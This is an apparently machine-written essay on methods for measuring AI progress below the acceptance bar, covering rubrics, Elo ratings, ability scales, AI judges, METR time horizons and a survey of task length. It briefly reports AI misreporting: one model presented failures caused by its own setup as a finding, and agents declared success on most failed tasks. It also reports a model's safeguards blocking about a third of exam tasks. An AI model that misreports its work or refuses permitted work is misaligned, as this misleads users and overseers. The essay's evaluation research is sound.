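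Artificial Analysis' newer *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a simulated test of ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. Tests like this could show whether the November rise holds up outside Playground's index. Forecasts depend heavily on whether it does. The best language model now finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Playground calculates that within a year this would rise to about nine in ten at the pace since September, but only to about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Two models released in the same month are weak evidence for choosing between these projections.

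### Checks for a reported jump

Recent reviews partly support both camps. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. They also describe Sun and Wang's study of several thousand models, which found gradual curves on all 12 benchmarks tested. That doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because an average over thousands of models can rise smoothly even if individual models jump. Berti and colleagues add that a curve of scores can't show whether an ability is emergent, and that the strongest evidence is a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability. Zhilin Zhao would want researchers to show that removing the mechanism removes the ability and that putting the mechanism back restores the ability.

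Havlík goes further, arguing that the dispute over metrics misses the point because the abilities of a large network are emergent, like other complex natural phenomena. That may be right as philosophy, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular score is about to jump. The following checks are more useful for that, and most don't require access to the model's weights.

1. Change the metric. Rescore the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, and compare the result with what a system that knows nothing would get. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, for simulated household robots, shows why this is worth doing. Its second and third entries completed 11.4% and 10.8% of the held-out tasks, but their partial-credit scores were 0.25 and 0.16.
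2. Add test items. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a system that passes 0.5% of tasks, testers need about 600 tasks. If the flat stretch disappears on a larger test, the earlier zeros came from the size of the test.
3. Look at single tasks. Have each version attempt the same task several times. A task that goes from no passes in ten to three and then eight suggests gradual improvement. If dozens of tasks go from none to ten in a single release, they probably share an obstacle that the new system has overcome.
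4. Repeat the run. Three training runs aren't enough to rule out luck, because if half of all runs learn a skill, three will agree by chance a quarter of the time. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model. They can run the finished model repeatedly, but that only measures luck in its answers and not luck in its training.
5. Hold the scaffold fixed, along with the budget and the judges. If the old model is no longer available, testers can still run the new one in the old scaffold and compare it with the old model's published score.

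## Measures that give credit below the bar

Testers can easily give an arithmetic answer partial credit by counting its wrong digits. An engagement ring or a research report has no digits to count, so testers who want to see progress below the acceptance bar have to build their own measure of partial credit. They usually mark the work against a rubric, compare two pieces of work side by side, estimate a system's ability from its results on many tests, or have another AI do the marking. Each method produces a score that can rise while the pass rate is still zero, but it is harder to work out how far that score is from the bar.

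### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of requirements that an evaluator marks separately. The score is usually the share that the work meets. A 20-item rubric for a floor plan might require that the file opens, every room has a label, the plan has a scale and the walls are in the right places. A plan that meets 13 of the 20 requirements scores 65%.

Epoch AI marks AI work this way in its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

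The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. But Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the models' acceptance score was zero.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could earn marks for a clear question, working code and tidy charts, and still be worthless because its main conclusion is wrong.

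Each item in a rubric is also scored pass/fail. A system that meets the 13 easy items on a 20-item rubric stays at 65% while it improves on the seven hard ones, until it meets one of them. A pass rate stays flat in the same way on a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks.

Average rubric scores can also understate the change that matters most to an employer. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with full marks and weighted all tasks equally, the average would have risen from 65% to about 68%, while the number of tasks Epoch could hand over would have risen from none to one. Dropping the task removes even that small rise in the average and makes it harder to compare rounds of tests.

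Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested them in November, so the rubric is the only way to tell whether they came closer than the October leaders.

### Turning marks into a verdict

Testers who use rubrics usually also want a pass rate, so they need a rule for turning a list of marks into one verdict. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, uses the strictest rule, under which an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The benchmark's designers chose this rule because they included only criteria they considered essential. They also report the average share of criteria met, which they think can be more informative for training models because it rewards partial progress.

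*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long jobs that agents carry out by typing commands, awards marks for subtasks and counts a run as a pass if it scores 0.95 or above. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the freelance marketplace Upwork took 322 jobs for which clients had already accepted a human freelancer's work and had experts write 5 to 20 criteria for each. The experts sorted the criteria into critical, important, optional and pitfall, and a job that misses a critical criterion cannot count as complete.

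The choice of rule can decide whether work passes. Suppose a floor plan meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria. It fails if every criterion is essential and passes if the cut is 0.95. Under Upwork's rule, it passes if the missed criterion is minor, such as the north arrow, and fails if it is critical, such as the position of a load-bearing wall. This rule is closest to how a client would judge the plan, but it works only if someone can list the critical requirements in advance.

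Mazeika and colleagues gave up their checklists because nobody could make them work for much of the Remote Labor Index. They replaced them with a single overall verdict, a method borrowed from the review of scientific papers and grant applications. This is quicker than a long checklist but gives no partial credit, so a nearly acceptable ring and an empty file both get a 1.

Rubrics can mislead even where a computer can measure everything. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tests 12 agents on computer science research and engineering, and compares each run's final score with a human's score on the same task. A run passes only if its program meets every threshold at once. Most of the runs that beat the human's final score still missed at least one threshold, and some runs passed with a score no higher than the human's. For example, a program might earn a high score by being extremely fast on nine kinds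 of data but fail because it is too slow on the tenth. Anyone who needs the tenth would reject it.

### Marks and passes on Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports both a pass rate and a mean score for every system it tests, so readers can see what each measure misses. More than 250 industry experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, and these became 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. About a tenth of the tasks are public. Computer programs do most of the marking. Each output gets a score from 0 to 100, and only full marks count as a pass.

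The public tasks fall into three overlapping groups by difficulty and coverage. The table gives results for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which had the highest overall pass rate (24.0%). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Group | Tasks | Pass rate | Mean score | Mean score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 | 43 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 | 17 |
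| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2 | 11 |

In the Near-Term group, the 38.1% of attempts that passed earned 100 marks each, contributing 38.1 points to the mean of 64.7. The other 26.6 points come from the 61.9% that failed, which averaged about 43 marks each. The system therefore did less than half of what the failed tasks required, on average, and the mean of 64.7 does not mean that the typical task was nearly two-thirds done.

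The mean score is most useful in the Last-Exam group, where most systems passed no tasks. Mean scores there ranged from 0.0 for GPT-5.4 in Codex to 12.8 for GPT-5.5 in a simplified scaffold built by Sun and colleagues. Small differences mean little because the group has only 38 tasks and the standard deviation between repeated runs was one or two points, but the gap between 0 and 12.8 is much larger than the variation between runs.

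Systems with similar pass rates can also differ a lot in how much of the failed work they get right. On the Near-Term tasks, GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 13.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, in a different scaffold, passed 12.7%. GPT-5.4's mean score was 22.8 and Qwen's was 35.8. On failed tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 11 marks and Qwen about 26.

That doesn't necessarily mean more of Qwen's failures were near misses, because of how Sun and colleagues award marks. Their most common method begins with a gate, a basic condition the work must meet before any other marks count. If the task is to program a cutting machine, for instance, a program with one tool collision scores zero, even if it would otherwise have cut a perfect part. The gate makes sense for a factory, but it means partial credit can jump too. A system that learns to avoid collisions may go from 0 to 90 on many tasks at once. A mean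 of 11 could come from a system that does a little of every task, or from one that does a few tasks almost perfectly and fails the gate on the rest.

Automatic marking also limits which tasks the exam can include. Sun and colleagues would reject a task that asks for a new role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing to compare the result with. They would accept one that asks for a copy of an existing game, because a program can check the map and the characters against the original. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept the open-ended work and gave up the rubric.

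Claude Fable 5's published score partly measures an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked about 35% of the exam's tasks, which the scaffold then sent to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered alone, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%, for a combined score of 22.0%. The combined score reflects the performance a customer would have received from the product.

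### Head-to-head comparisons

Evaluators often find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to rate one on its own. Mazeika and colleagues use such comparisons to compute Elo scores on the Remote Labor Index. They show evaluators two AI deliverables for the same project, with the professional's work as a reference, and ask which is closer to being acceptable and which has the higher overall quality. The one closer to being acceptable wins unless both clear the bar, in which case the one with the higher overall quality wins. Three evaluators judge each pair, and a three-way split counts as a tie.

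A rating system then converts all these wins, losses and ties into one score for each agent. Mazeika and colleagues fix the human professionals at 1,000. An agent rated R should match or beat a professional with a probability of

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − R) / 400))

Manus had the highest rating in October 2025, 509, which is 491 points below the human baseline. Dividing 491 by 400 gives about 1.23, and 10^1.23 is about 17, so the odds against Manus winning a comparison with the baseline are about 17 to 1, a chance of about 5.6%. The table shows the same calculation for the other agents alongside the automation rate that evaluators measured directly.

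| Agent | Elo score | Chance implied by Elo | Measured automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The ratings are too optimistic for all six agents, by a factor of about two to four. Chance could almost explain the error on Manus, since six passes out of 240 are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%, but it doesn't explain well why all six errors are in the same direction.

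The likelier explanation is that a single rating has to fit both results against professionals and results between agents. If the rating depended only on results against professionals, Manus would score about 364 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 170, a gap of nearly 200 points. The published gap is 98. When agents compete with each other, the weaker one still wins fairly often, which pulls the ratings together. Wins against professionals are also scarce, since the six agents passed only 25 projects in 1,440 attempts. The many comparisons between agents give a lot of information about which agent is better, but the distance from any of them to the human baseline depends on those 25 passes.

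Elo ratings reflect the quality of failed work, which the automation rate ignores. ChatGPT agent passed three projects and Sonnet 4.5 passed five, yet ChatGPT agent has the higher rating, presumably because its failed work was often better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that newer models generally rank higher and that progress is measurable even when automation rates are near zero. Exceptions include GPT-5, which came out a month after ChatGPT agent but ranks below it.

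Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of the comparisons behind the ratings, against 94.4% of pass/fail verdicts. This gap overstates the difference in consistency, because agreement on verdicts is likely when almost everything fails, whereas random answers to a three-way question would agree only about 33% of the time. Evaluators contradicted each other, one preferring the first deliverable and the other the second, in only 5.9% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to mention. Comparisons also take longer, averaging 17.4 minutes against 11.4 for a verdict.

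A large Elo gap, like the robot policies' high odds, can come from a small difference in quality. If an agent makes every ring slightly better than its rival does, it wins every comparison, even if a client would refuse all the rings.

Comparing AI directly with a professional avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the tasks, because an AI can match an expert on a self-contained task and still be unable to do the expert's job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

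Elo scores would have been most interesting during 2026, when the automation rate rose from a few percent to 41.3%. Scale Labs still describes the Elo score on its leaderboard as a way to see progress long before full automation, but it lists only automation rates for the newer models. Any Elo scores for them have to be derived from pass rates, which would put Fable 5.2 at about 939, compared with 364 for Manus. Scores derived this way contain no information about failed work, so they can't show whether the agents were already improving quickly before the pass rate began to climb.

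### Estimating ability from many tests

Elo scores are log-odds in different units, with 174 points to one unit. Item response theory uses the same arithmetic but puts a task in place of the opponent. In its simplest form,

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the system's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the system passes half the time. Each extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of passing every task.

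The table shows the chance of passing each of two tasks, a logo with a difficulty of 0 and an engagement ring with a difficulty of 3, as a system's ability rises one unit at a time.

| Ability | Logo | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.7% |
| −1 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 50.0% |

Testing only rings shows a gain of 4 percentage points over the first three versions and 38 over the last three, while testing only logos shows gains of 38 and then 22. The system improved at a constant rate throughout, and using both tasks makes this visible because the early gains are larger on logos and the later gains are larger on rings.

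In practice, the tester has to work out the abilities and difficulties from the results. Suppose a system passes the logo 50 times out of 100 and the ring 5 times. The log-odds are 0 and −2.9, so the ring is 2.9 units harder. If a second system passes the logo 73 times out of 100, its ability is 1 unit higher. The formula predicts that it will pass the ring about 13% of the time, so it gets credit for progress towards the ring before it has tried one.

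Mantell and Stewart give an example from the video game Slay the Spire. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, a difference of 5.5 units. The best human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest setting, which puts them 3.3 units above Astra. By the formula, they should win about 99.9% of games at the basic setting. A test that used only the basic setting would show Astra about two percentage points behind the best players and almost completely hide the 3.3-unit gap.

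The calculation assumes that a single ability explains every result and that the ring is 2.9 units harder than the logo for every system. These assumptions fail if systems improve unevenly. For example, a developer might give the first system a tool for checking 3D models, raising its pass rate on rings from 5% to 40% without improving its logos. A method that allows only one ability would represent this jump in one skill as a moderate general improvement, overstating the gain on logos and understating the gain on rings.

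Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the idea on a large scale, with whole benchmarks in place of the logo and the ring. It combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the index accounts for each benchmark's estimated difficulty. According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led on 23 October 2026 with 169, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166.

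These scores can change even when the models don't. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. New test results probably changed the estimates, so only scores calculated at the same time can reliably show a trend. Astra's lead on the combined scale also depended on which tests the scale included. When Lee scored mathematics and software engineering separately, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

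The larger problem for anyone interested in jobs is that the scale has no acceptance bar. A model that scores 169 is more capable than one that scores 157, but neither score indicates whether a client would accept the model's work. In November, the index's top two models both failed to meet Epoch's employee standard.

One way to locate the bar is to place people on the same scale as AI models. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with a closely related scale that covers only technical and scientific skills that benchmarks measure. By its estimates, AI models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but warns that the data on human performance are sparse. One reader objected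 that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, so the labels obscure what the numbers mean. The objection is fair, because outscoring accountants on a test they take is evidence of knowledge, but doesn't establish that a model can do the accounts an employer needs done.

### Automated judges

Human evaluators need about 137 hours in total to score one system on the Remote Labor Index. An AI judge could do this far more cheaply and could also give every deliverable a graded score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opens the human and AI deliverables in professional software, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's version.

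The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier systems (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max). Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of their work, so the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge passed about the same share. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It overestimated the pass rates by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3.

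Matching an overall pass rate is a weak form of calibration. The four earlier systems made 960 deliverables, and people passed 3.3% of them, or about 32. The threshold guaranteed that the judge would also pass about 32, but not necessarily the same ones. A judge that scores attractive work above correct work could have been wrong about most of the work it passed and still matched the rate. The error would appear only when new models began to produce attractive work more often.

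The bell-curve formula gives a rough estimate of the judge's error. Assuming the standard deviation of quality stayed the same, the human verdicts imply that GPT-5.5's work was 0.3 standard deviations better than the earlier systems', and Opus 4.8's a little under 0.5. The judge's verdicts imply a gain of more than 0.9 for both. By this estimate, the judge detected a real improvement but overstated it two- or threefold.

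According to the Center, the judge fails because it has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. Detecting a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture takes skill with professional software, one of the agents' weakest areas. A better judge might therefore become available only once the agents have improved too.

The judge ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. It correctly placed both new models well ahead of the old ones, so the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress. However, dividing its scores by a fixed number wouldn't give accurate pass rates. The two overestimates already differ, and if the judge had overstated Fable 5.2's 41.3% by a factor of 2.9, its pass rate for that model would have been about 120%, which is impossible. To keep the judge accurate, people would have to check a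 sample of each new model's work and reset the threshold.

OpenAI's experience with GDPval was similar but milder. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for them. An average agreement rate can hide a consistent bias, and the Remote Labor Index judge favoured the newest models, where an accurate score mattered most. Sun and colleagues are more cautious. They use an AI judge only where an ordinary program can't do the marking, and they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence. They reject any task that a tester could mark only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

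### How much work is left

For a client, the distance to the bar is the work still needed to make the result usable. A rubric comes closest to describing that work because it lists the missing requirements, though for a system at 65%, those may be much harder to meet than the ones it has already met. Elo scores place the human standard at a known point, but their estimate of the distance to it is based on only a few wins. An ability scale can measure how much harder one test is than another, but it can include the bar only if people have taken the same tests. An automated judge can show whether a system is getting better or worse, but it currently overstates the size of the change.

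None of these measures counts the time it takes to find out what is wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* shows why that time matters. Its best model passed 28.3% of tasks and the average model 6.4%, in runs that averaged 89 minutes. Many failed agents had made partial progress when they ran out of time, and some might have finished if they'd had longer. Others stopped early because they hadn't checked their work properly.

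Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, found the second problem to be very common on its own benchmark. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that the agent had declared success in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini. Zapier calculates partial credit as the share of checks that an agent passes, but leaves it out of the headline score. An evaluator with a list of checks finds the fault immediately, but a customer has only the agent's claim that the job is done. A result that passes 95% of the checks but has one hidden error could therefore take longer to fix than one that passes 80% and is obviously unfinished.

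## Task length and whether automation arrives in jumps

A customer who can't check an AI's work wants to know which jobs it will probably get wrong, and the obvious guess is the long ones. If that guess is right, how long a job takes a person indicates when AI will take it over. Workers whose jobs are all about the same length might then lose that work at about the same time.

### The success–duration curve

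A success–duration curve plots the pass rate against how long the tasks take a human. The time axis is usually logarithmic, so the distance from 1 to 10 hours is the same as from 10 to 100. The slope is the change in the log-odds of passing when tasks become ten times longer.

The table compares two invented systems. Each passes half of the one-hour tasks before an improvement and half of the four-hour tasks after it. The first system has a steep curve, with log-odds of passing that fall by 6 for every tenfold increase in task length, while the second has a flat curve, with log-odds that fall by 0.3.

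| Task length | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 100% | 55% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 97% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 86% | 48% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 3% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 3% | 41% | 45% |

With the steep curve, people who do two-hour tasks see the AI's pass rate rise from one in seven to six in seven. People who do 16-hour tasks notice almost nothing, but the next improvement of the same size will raise the pass rate on their tasks from 3% to 50%. With the flat curve, everyone sees a gain of four or five percentage points.

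Both systems quadrupled the length of task they pass half the time, so reporting only that figure would make the two improvements look identical.

### METR's time horizon

METR reports a figure of this kind and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

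Each AI agent then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of passing = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, α sets the height of the curve and β sets its steepness. Log-odds of zero mean a pass rate of 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β. If t is in minutes, α is 3 and β is 0.5, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. An agent with these values should pass 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is about nine minutes.

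A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time they were attempted, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

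*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks have since become too easy to measure the leading models well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

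METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the tasks in the update that a program can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful.

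The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, each horizon would be wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time would stay the same. However, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the errors would vary with task length and the doubling time could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

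### A survey of workers

Most people don't write software, so a steep curve for software tasks is weak evidence about their jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied a much wider range of work to find out whether progress in ordinary jobs follows a steep curve, which it calls a crashing wave, or a flat one, which it calls a rising tide.

They began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. From its 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 picked out 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, with all the necessary information in about 150 words. The results so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Half of the examples would take a person more than 2.75 hours, and a tenth would take more than 25 hours.

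For each example, five language models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues then recruited people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't tell them that an AI had written the answers. Each person rated all five answers to an example from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would see them.

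| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful, because the work needs substantial or complete redoing |
| 4–6 | Useful after a person edits it |
| 7 | Usable as it is, and just good enough |
| 8 | Usable as it is, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as it is, and better than an average worker's |

The main pass mark is 7, because a lower rating means a person still has to do some of the work. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers reached it.

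Task length had little effect on pass rates. When a task was ten times longer, the log-odds of a pass fell by 0.27, which lowers a 60% pass rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a decline of 3.5 to 9.7 points in roughly half of the 22 job groups, and couldn't distinguish the decline from zero in the rest.

They also calculated the slope from METR's original data and got −1.08, which is four times as steep as the survey's but much shallower than that of the first invented system in the table above. On a curve with that slope, an agent that passes half of one-hour tasks would pass about 75% of six-minute tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so the log-odds of passing tasks of any given length rise by about 1.08 a year. Going from a 10% pass rate to 90% takes a rise of 4.4, or about four years.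 The wave would therefore take years to pass even on METR's tasks, though it would move faster if individual models' curves are steeper than this estimate. A single task could still go from failing to passing much faster, because a model tends to pass the same task every time or fail it every time.

Mertens and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones and newer models with older ones. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, and the advantage shrank as tasks grew longer. Newer models did better by about the same amount at every length, as expected if automation arrives like a rising tide. Frontier models, the best available at the time, passed about 60% of tasks lasting an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their pass rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, whatever the length of the task. The study's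 projection to 2030 extends this trend.

### Three pass marks for the same ratings

Mertens and colleagues gave results for two stricter pass marks, 8 and 9. Overall, 60% of answers were rated 7 or higher, 49.7% 8 or higher, and 27% were rated 9. The table shows pass rates by task length, calculated from their fitted curves.

| Task length | Good enough (7 or more) | As good as an average worker (8 or more) | Better than an average worker (9) |
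|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 59% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% |

A newspaper could use the same answers and ratings to report that AI already does most text-based office tasks well enough (first column), that it matches an ordinary worker about half the time (second column), or that people still do at least as well as AI on most tasks (third column). An employer who needs a routine letter might care about the first column, while one whose business depends on unusually good writing might care only about the third.

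The curves for pass marks of 7, 8 and 9 have almost the same shape, so changing the pass mark mostly shifts the whole curve up or down. Because the curves are nearly flat, a small shift greatly changes the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a curve crosses 50%. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the pass rate at any given length by only about 10 percentage points, but it shortens the horizon from about 100 hours to about two and a half. At 9, the fitted curve would cross 50% at a fraction of a second, which is meaningless because the AI is below 50% at every length in the survey.

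The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. In the survey, a year of progress raised the log-odds of passing by 0.41, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered them by 0.31 for the same frontier models. A year of progress therefore made up for tasks becoming more than 20 times longer, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months. With METR's slope of −1.08, the same yearly gain would make up for tasks becoming only 2.4 times longer, and the doubling time would be more than nine months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in pass rates.

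They don't apply this preference consistently, however. They write that progress is even faster at higher pass marks, because the doubling time falls from 2.7 months at a pass mark of 7 to 1.6 months at 9. But the share of answers that fail takes longer to halve at the highest pass mark, 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years. The 1.6-month doubling time is probably due in good part to the flatter curve at that pass mark.

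Claims about horizons in real work need the same care. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with horizons measured on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR estimates are 33 times as long as the OpenAI horizon and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large is probably real.

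The ratio of 33 fits either the survey's slope or METR's, but how much it matters depends on which slope OpenAI's curve has. On tasks of the length at which the METR estimate gives 80%, OpenAI's staff would see a pass rate of about 73% with the survey's slope, a modest shortfall, and about 44% with METR's. The horizon is only one point on the success–duration curve, which is one reason Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing the whole curve.

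### How far to trust the survey

The 60% applies only to tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with. If AI failed all the tasks that GPT-4 screened out, the share for the whole catalogue would be about 38%. The screening was fairly lenient, since a task passed if a language model could save 10% of the worker's time, but it still removed a large share of physical work. Mertens and colleagues say they make no claim about all human work.

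The examples also cover only the written part of a job, because GPT-5 kept just those that a model could complete entirely in text. A mechanic's task might become a request for a written inspection plan, and a good plan would pass even though the machine was still broken. The highest pass rate, 69%, was for installation, maintenance and repair. It shows that experienced people in those trades would usually accept an AI's writing about their work, not that AI could do 69% of a mechanic's tasks.

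Limiting answers to text may also have flattened the curve. The computing and mathematical tasks in the survey took people 20 hours on average, yet a model answered each in no more than 700 words. Twenty hours of programming would normally produce files that must run and work together, and a single mistake could break them. A 700-word answer has about as many places to go wrong whether the task takes a person two hours or 20. This would explain why even these tasks had a slope of only −0.29, although METR found a steep curve for software.

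Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should instead make the curve steeper, since it would lower the AI's scores on longer tasks if those tasks need longer answers. They add that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the models rarely reached the limit. Their argument works if the evaluators marked answers down for what was missing. An evaluator who judged only what was on the page would not notice that the AI had answered a 20-hour task with two pages of advice.

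METR's choice of tasks has the opposite effect. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split into separate pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its longer tasks therefore tend to have more steps that depend on one another, and the chain-of-steps formula predicts lower pass rates for those. A long task in an ordinary job may be long because it involves reading 50 similar files. Mertens and colleagues suggest that such differences explain much of the gap between the two slopes, which seems more likely than a fault in their statistics. They checked the obvious possible fault, which is that workers only estimated how long each task takes, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs.

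The hypothetical manager is a weaker point of the study, because nobody had to use the answers, and an evaluator reading a plan or an analysis can't always tell whether it would work. Evaluators also had no human answer to compare with the AI's. But they didn't know that the answers came from an AI, so prejudice for or against AI shouldn't have affected the ratings much. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

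Only about one in a hundred of the survey's examples would take a person longer than five days, so little data supports the fitted curve beyond that point. If pass rates fell sharply for month-long projects, these data would not show it.

### Freelance projects of different lengths

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because the AI has to deliver finished files, not just text. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken professionals. The AI pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, though they should have fallen if longer projects were harder for AI.

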